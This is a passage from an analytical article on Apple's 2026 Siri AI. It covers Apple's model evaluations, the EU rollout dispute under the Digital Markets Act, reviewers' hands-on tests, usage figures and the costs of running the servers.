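| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Core, images | Not given | Not given | Not given | Over 61% |

The last column makes the results comparable, because Apple left out the prompts on which graders had no preference in the bottom row but not in the others. The server model improved far more than the small on-device one, but on more than half the image prompts, graders preferred neither server model.

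Apple also had graders score replies one at a time. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud was about 36% higher than with the 2025 server model, and its score for following instructions was 21% higher. AFM 3 Cloud Pro scored roughly 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud for satisfaction with text. These are relative gains, and Apple doesn't give the underlying scores, so a 36% gain could mean a rise from 50 to 68 out of 100, or from 70 to 95.

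The two gains in satisfaction put a rough limit on how good the older model was. If they are on the same scale and Apple used similar prompts for both comparisons, AFM 3 Cloud Pro scored about 50% higher than the 2025 server model (1.36 × 1.10 ≈ 1.5). The older model then couldn't have scored more than about two-thirds of the maximum. That would mean the graders found plenty wrong with the model that Federighi described in June 2025 as "GPT-4o class in many regards".

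The graders worked for Apple, and Apple doesn't say how many prompts they judged or how much the results might be due to chance. A margin of 64.7% to 8.7% is too wide to be chance unless the test was tiny. But a company's own graders may be more likely than its customers to share its idea of a good answer. For example, graders who had learned to reward short, cautious replies would favour a model trained to write them.

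The results also cannot show that Apple caught up with its rivals, because the published comparisons are only with its own earlier models. By contrast, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the previous generation, compared its models with other developers' open models and found that Apple's matched or beat those of similar size. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) judged the new models to be far behind the best from American laboratories, based partly on a benchmark result that someone had posted on Reddit.

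Apple's graders judged how well the models followed instructions, how truthful they were and how they presented their answers. Apple gives no figure for how often Siri completes a task, such as finding an address in a message and adding it to a route. A model can write much better answers and still fail at a task, for example by picking the wrong person from someone's contacts. Apple had held back the personalised Siri because it failed too often at tasks like these.

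Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks "later this summer", but it doesn't seem to have published one for AFM 3. The previous year's report (Apple, 2025) came out on 17 July, about five weeks after the company's developer conference. In late October, Simon noted that Apple hadn't published a model card (a developer's description of a model and its performance) for Core Advanced either, so he compiled one from his own measurements. Apple may simply be late. It would have less reason to hurry if its models compared poorly with rivals', but the delay alone doesn't show that they do.

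### Whether a chatbot had to wait for the models

The technical evidence gives some support to the idea that Apple lacked a good enough model. Apple turned to Google for a better foundation than its own, and its graders strongly preferred the resulting server model to the one Apple had built alone. Models that can interpret pictures had also improved across the industry. Willison pointed out that these models let Siri read whatever is on the screen without developers having to write special code for each app. He called them "a much less mature category in June 2024". After what had happened that year, he still refused to believe any of Apple's announcements until he could see them working.

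Apple's 2025 models could already understand images and call tools, according to its report on them, and other companies had built popular chatbots on older models. Apple was reportedly testing its own chatbot that spring, so it could probably have released a passable one in 2025. The graders' later verdict suggests that it would have been embarrassing next to ChatGPT. That is a good reason to wait for a better model, but it doesn't mean Apple was unable to build a chatbot.

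Apple could also have used another company's model sooner than it did. It needed a supplier willing to accept its terms, and it had to decide that its own models weren't enough. It doesn't seem to have needed to invent anything new, since Private Cloud Compute already existed.

Much of the new architecture serves purposes other than chat. The index and the toolbox are meant to let Siri find things and do things, as Apple promised in 2024. Creative Strategies' *WWDC 2026* describes this as the philosophy Apple has followed from the start, which is to build AI into its operating system and its own apps and then open it to developers.

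Rockwell's two questions differ in the same way. To answer what friends were bringing, Siri needed access to personal messages, a search that works by meaning and a model that could make sense of the results. To suggest drinks, it needed only general knowledge and the list of dishes. Since December 2024, anyone with a recent iPhone could have typed that list to Siri and had ChatGPT suggest the drinks. The need for better models therefore explains the personalised Siri's delay more convincingly than it explains Apple's decision that Siri should answer the second question too.

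## How Siri AI has performed since its release

Apple's engineers published no figure for how often Siri AI completes a task, but outsiders have been able to try it since 14 September 2026, when Apple released it as a beta with iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. The beta label means users should expect faults. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the company's November earnings call, reports that Siri AI on the iPhone needs a 15 Pro or later and that Apple doesn't offer it to children under 13.

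### What people received, and where

The Siri app keeps a user's conversations and syncs them between devices. *I spent a week with Siri AI*, a Tom's Guide review of the June beta, describes the app as a hub for past requests and says it was easy to return to one to follow up on a project. Craig Federighi gave this as the app's purpose. Siri AI also includes a Siri mode in the Camera app, writing tools and a broader version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows.

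In the spring Gurman had reported that users would be able to set chats to delete themselves, and to add other companies' chatbots to Siri through "extensions". Self-deleting chats suit people who want no record of a conversation, such as someone asking about a medical symptom on a shared family iPad. With an extension, a user who doubts Siri's answer can ask another chatbot without opening a second app. Apple would still control how people reach those chatbots, as it did with ChatGPT in 2024, but it now has its own chatbot as well.

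Siri AI's availability depends on country, language and device.

| Place or language | Status by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| US English | Released on 14 September |
| English in other markets, including the UK, India and Australia | Listed by Apple by 13 October |
| French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish | Added in October |
| iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the EU | Not available, with no date |
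| Mac and Vision Pro in the EU | Included in Apple's plans from the start |
| China | Left out of the September release |

John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, told analysts in November that the September release was for "U.S. English users". Rijo notes that Apple's publicity for the Apple TV was broader, listing English-language Siri AI in eight markets. For now, the languages added in October mostly help people in places like Brazil, Mexico, Japan and South Korea, because iPhone owners in France, Portugal and Spain still can't use Siri AI on their phones.

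### Why iPhones in the EU don't have it

Apple announced the European delay on the same day as Siri AI. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes extra duties on the largest technology platforms. Article 6(7) requires the owners of these platforms to let other companies use the same operating system features that their own products use. If Siri can read a user's messages and act inside other apps, Apple has to make it possible for ChatGPT or Claude to do so too.

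Apple says this would give any virtual assistant direct access to private data without the protections users need. It points out that security researchers have shown that AI systems can be hijacked to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed a "Trusted System Agent", software that would stand between other companies' assistants and the iPhone's features. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then phase in this system over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission, which enforces the law, rejected this and every other proposal it made.

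The Commission replied the next day. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that nothing in the law stops Apple from introducing new products. He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, which would deny every other AI agent an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore quotes him as saying that Apple wanted the exemption for "at least 18 months" and had been unable to develop a way of sharing access that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

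Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same offer, in which Apple would have started with Siri and let its competitors catch up over a year and a half. Apple sees this as a gradual roll-out, while the Commission sees it as an exemption. They agree that the law doesn't ban Siri AI, but disagree about whether Apple could have safely given other assistants equal access from the first day.

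Apple's security concern is serious, because an assistant that can both read and send emails is exposed to prompt injection. But Siri AI does both too, so Apple is really arguing that it can be trusted to manage the danger and that it can't yet vouch for others. Apple also has a commercial reason to resist, because the law would require it to share Siri's access to the rest of the iPhone, which is Siri's main advantage over better-known chatbots.

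The dispute doesn't affect Macs because the law applies to each platform separately. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists iOS, Android and Windows, but not macOS, as the operating systems on which developers have these rights. It repeats that companies alone decide whether to launch a product in the EU. The Commission has made a similar demand of Google, opening proceedings on how to give other companies' AI agents the same access to Android that Gemini has.

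Some European writers think Apple is using the law as an excuse. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argues that Siri AI probably wasn't finished, many languages were missing, and blaming the EU was convenient. Missing languages may have made the delay less damaging for Apple, but they can't fully explain it, because Apple could have released the English version in Ireland as it did in the UK. More convincingly, the article says Apple could have launched Siri AI without certain extras, as Google sometimes does with Gemini.

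A Siri that could chat but couldn't read messages or control apps would have given Apple much less to share with its competitors. If the law would have allowed that version, Apple chose to offer Europeans no new Siri on their phones rather than one that could only chat. This fits Federighi's claim that Apple never wanted a separate chatbot. Apple may also have thought that withholding everything would put more pressure on the Commission.

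Relations have since improved, at least in public. Tim Cook, then still chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). The two sides were still giving different accounts in August, when *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) contrasted Apple's version with the Commission's Q&A page. In June Apple had accused regulators of refusing to "engage constructively". In October it added a sentence to its small print saying it was working constructively with the EU on a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*).

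By 2 November, mobiFlip had repeated a podcaster's remark from an Apple event that the outlook was more hopeful than the small print suggested. mobiFlip guessed that the launch would come in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5.

The delay also affects products that depend on Siri. Apple isn't selling its new HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, in the EU. Schwuchow contrasts the publicity in the EU with the publicity in the US, where Apple's October announcements centred on Siri AI. HomeView's dependence on Siri supports the idea that Apple wanted a conversational Siri partly for new kinds of hardware.

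European sales might eventually help show whether Siri AI sells iPhones, because Apple sells the same phones there without it. If upgrades slowed in the EU but not in the US, the lack of Siri AI would be one possible reason. The comparison will be hard to make from Apple's published accounts, though, because their "Europe" region also includes India, the Middle East and Africa.

Apple said at the June announcement that Siri AI wouldn't be available in China, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026). Companies need official approval to offer generative AI to the public there. As of January 2026, Apple hadn't released the earlier Apple Intelligence features in mainland China either.

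### Trying the summer beta

Many of the detailed tests date from June and July, when Siri AI was available only in beta versions of iOS 27 and Apple could still fix the faults people found. Good results would show that Apple had built what it promised, but not why it wanted a chatbot.

*I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims* (Jones, 2026), an article for Cult of Mac, describes a test that repeated three demonstrations from Apple's keynote, using questions about Jones's own life. Nearly all the results were as good as those Apple had shown. Outsiders could not test the personalised Siri in 2024, and some suspected that it worked only in Apple's video. Jones's test rules this out for the new version, but Apple had chosen the tasks, presumably ones that Siri did well.

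Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* avoids that problem by repeating requests that its author first tried on Siri in 2018, so they couldn't have been chosen to suit the new version. One was "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office". The older Siri had always had trouble with "near my office", which requires it to look up where the user works before searching for restaurants. The new Siri handled the request flawlessly.

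For a comparison with Google's assistant, Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, gave both the same errand:

1. Find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message.
2. Check whether it would be open at the weekend.
3. Arrange lunch there.

Siri found the message, looked up the opening hours on the web and, when asked, wrote a ready-to-send email to the acquaintance. Gemini couldn't find the message, even though Bhutani had given it access to his messages, and then couldn't find a test invitation he had sent by email. It got the opening hours right and wrote a reply, but put the text in the chat instead of a draft email. Bhutani spent five minutes going back and forth with it.

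He then asked for help planning his day. Siri mentioned the lunch and picked out overdue tasks in an email from Asana, a program for managing work. It also suggested that he reply to an invitation to a watch enthusiasts' meeting or get his watches ready to take along. He called the result "absolutely brilliant".

These tests suited Siri, because Apple had designed it to search a user's messages and email. One person ran them on his own phone over two days. Gemini may have failed because of a faulty connection to his messages rather than a general weakness, and repeating the errand on several phones would help show which. Still, Apple had promised in 2024 that the personalised Siri would do almost exactly this, and an early beta did it on the first attempt.

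Reviewers disagreed more about how well Siri handled conversation. Techlicious tested follow-up questions by asking Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asking which other alarms were set for around that time. Siri listed two, at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the reviewer called them just "those". It also corrected itself when told that a payment it had found wasn't the latest one, and it answered a second question about a World Cup match without the reviewer naming the teams again.

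The reviewer at Tom's Guide, by contrast, found that Siri AI "stumbles a lot with follow up questions" and lacked the fluid conversation of Meta AI and Google's spoken mode, Gemini Live. The two reviewers may have been using different versions of the beta. They may also have wanted different things from it, since a follow-up about an alarm has one right answer, while a spoken discussion can change subject. If so, Siri was better at remembering the previous request than at holding a long conversation, which is what people usually go to a chatbot for.

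Federico Viticci used the beta daily for a month and gave it a mixed review in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026). He found it a "dramatically better Siri" for the things people already ask of Siri. It understood loosely worded commands and could often do several things at once, such as setting multiple timers. But it also broke often when he used it, it couldn't work with other companies' apps, and its models felt about two years old to him. He spent the first couple of weeks trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, with Siri, then decided that this was the wrong standard to judge it by.

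He still predicted that Siri would be a serious threat to OpenAI, because most people use the free version of ChatGPT and don't need the best model. By his reasoning, a chatbot that is good enough can win users if it is already on their phones. That would justify Apple's decision even if Siri never matched ChatGPT in a direct comparison, but this was a forecast, and he admitted that the product wasn't for him.

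*I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026), published by Stuff in July, compares the two chatbots' answers. The prompts included a question about a journey across New York, a request for a four-line poem about Wi-Fi in the style of a medieval bard, and questions about whether lying is ever acceptable and who won the 2034 World Cup, which hasn't taken place. Grabham printed the answers verbatim, so readers can judge them for themselves.

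Some of the questions are too well known to distinguish modern chatbots. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People often say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Psychologists have used this puzzle for two decades, and language models will have been trained on many copies of it. The New York question is more revealing because the right answer changes. ChatGPT gave the subway fare as $2.90, but the city had raised it to $3 in January.

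Grabham tested Siri as a rival to ChatGPT, using ten questions that needed nothing from the user's own phone. Bhutani tested it as the assistant that Apple had promised in 2024, and both tests needed something from the phone. The two articles give very different impressions of how Siri compares with other assistants.

### The release and the 125 requests

David Pogue, a technology journalist who had used the beta all summer, gave the finished version 125 requests in the week it came out to see how often it "gets things right". *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Snell, 2026) quotes his verdict that it's "a life changer" and replaces most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude.

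Jason Snell, who runs the Apple site Six Colors, agrees that Siri AI "really works", but reports "a few failures" among the 125, without giving an exact number. He says they show where Apple needs to improve, especially in connecting Siri to more apps, including Apple's own Health app. Viticci had complained about missing apps in July, and Apple had not solved the problem after two more months of work.

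Pogue's report of "a few" failures allows only a rough comparison with the Siri that Apple had refused to release. Robby Walker reportedly told his staff in early 2025 that the new features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time. At those rates, Pogue would have seen between 25 and 42 failures, which is more than a few. His requests may have been easier than Apple's internal tests, and many of them may not have involved personal data. Even so, Siri seems to have become a good deal more reliable.

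How he chose the requests weakens his test more than their number does. If Siri's true success rate on requests like his were 95%, chance would usually move the result by no more than about four percentage points. But someone who has used a product for three months has learned what it can do and how to ask for it. He was also the only judge, and he had been "growing more and more excited" about Siri. Trying 125 different things shows the range of what Siri can do, but not whether it gets the same request right every time, and an assistant that handles a request one day and fails the next is hard to rely on.

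An older test shows how to do this more systematically. In 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures put the same 800 questions to Siri, Google Assistant, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana, according to MacRumors (2018). Siri understood 99% of them and answered 78.5% correctly, up from 66.1% in a similar test in April 2017. Readers could therefore compare Siri with its competitors and with its own earlier results.

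Such percentages can also mislead. In the 2018 test, Siri answered almost four in five questions correctly but still had a poor reputation, presumably because people remembered its failures or wanted things that the 800 questions didn't cover. A modern version of the test would need to include conversations of several turns and requests that depend on personal data. Ideally, the judges wouldn't know which assistant had given each answer, since Siri's reputation could bias them either way.

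### Conversation or timers

In answer to an analyst's question on the November earnings call, Ternus said that Siri had "long been popular" and handles "more than 2.5 billion requests every day". Rijo points out that this figure covers every version of Siri, including the ones on devices that can't run Siri AI. AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026) describes it as a figure that Apple "revisited", so the company had evidently given it before the call. The figure therefore reflects habits that people formed with the older Siri and doesn't measure Siri AI's success.

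Counting requests wouldn't distinguish timers from conversation. Someone who sets three timers while cooking makes as many requests as someone who asks for a recipe and then asks two questions about it. If Apple counts each turn of a chat separately, a few talkative users could greatly raise the total.

Apple didn't disclose how many people use Siri AI, what share of devices run the beta, or how often people use the features that need its servers. The last figure would be the best indication of whether people chat with Siri, since open-ended conversation relies mostly on the server models and setting a timer doesn't. Ternus said only that Apple was "very pleased with the reviews and feedback".

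The remaining evidence is a handful of personal accounts from people who write about Apple. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the beta period, describes asking Siri trivia questions before trying any other chatbot, because opening Siri is easier than opening the ChatGPT app. Apple hoped for this behaviour, and it supports Federighi's old argument that people would rather not go somewhere else to use AI. The author found Siri good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use.

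Others were slower to change how they use Siri. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) writes that he has long used Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages while driving, and that its shortcomings taught him not to try much else. He expected to need time to get used to the new version. Snell has trained himself so thoroughly not to use Siri that he forgets about it unless he's testing it. Both men write about Apple for a living and knew that Siri had improved. Most iPhone owners follow the news less closely and may spend years using Siri only for simple tasks like setting timers, so low use of conversation in the first few months wouldn't prove that people don't want it.

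A readers' poll published with Bhutani's comparison also gives a little evidence on whether better AI would persuade people to change phones. In it, 17% said they would consider switching platforms for better AI features, and another 19% said they would if the AI protected their privacy. The rest wouldn't switch, either because AI wasn't worth the effort (36%) or because they were too settled where they were (28%). A question about switching is closer to Apple's worry than one about upgrading. But only 72 people had voted, all readers of a site about Android, and people who say they would consider switching may not do it.

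### Who pays for the conversations

Setting a timer with the older Siri cost Apple almost nothing, but a long conversation on Apple's servers uses computing power with every reply. Apple's finance chief told analysts that Apple will charge these costs to its Services business, which includes the App Store and iCloud and is Apple's most profitable business. Rijo puts the gross margin of Services at 76%, so Apple keeps 76 cents of each dollar of Services revenue after direct costs.

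Apple's services brought in $31.6 billion in the September quarter, so Siri AI's servers would have to cost about $316 million a quarter, or roughly $1.3 billion a year, to reduce the services margin by one percentage point. That annual figure is somewhat more than Apple reportedly pays Google for help with the models. Apple hasn't said what the servers cost or how much of the work runs on Google's infrastructure, but the cost will grow if people start using Siri as they use ChatGPT.

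Apple is also changing its accounts so that phone sales help pay for the assistant. It already records part of each device's price as revenue over time, because the buyer has paid for software and online services that Apple will provide later. That deferred part will now also cover Siri AI, including the use of servers, at no extra charge to customers.

Research is a bigger expense. Apple expects operating costs of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion in the December quarter, 11% to 13% more than a year earlier, and its finance chief attributed the rise to research and development, "in particular AI". The increase is $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion for the quarter. Not all of that is for Siri, and much of it may go towards products Apple hasn't announced. But the increase is at least twice what Apple reportedly pays Google in a year, so the fee for Google's technology is a small part of what Apple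 now spends on AI.

Apple sets a daily limit on Siri AI use and plans to sell extra capacity to people who reach it, much as OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions with higher limits. This lets Apple offer a chatbot to everyone without paying for unlimited use, and heavy users will cover some of the cost.

Investors don't yet have the information to judge whether this will work. They would need to know the number of users, the cost of the servers, how many people reach the daily limit, and what Apple can charge those people. MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026) lists Siri AI among the main subjects of the call, alongside sales of the new iPhone Duo and the rising cost of memory. Since then, investors such as Gene Munster have expressed more doubt about whether Siri can compete with AI agents than about whether its revenue can cover the cost of its servers.

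Paid capacity also changes Apple's incentives. When Federighi and Greg Joswiak criticised chatbots designed to keep people talking, Apple earned nothing from long conversations. Apple still loses money on each extra reply to someone using the free allowance, so it has a reason to keep those chats short. But once people start buying more capacity, Apple will earn money from the users who talk to Siri the most.
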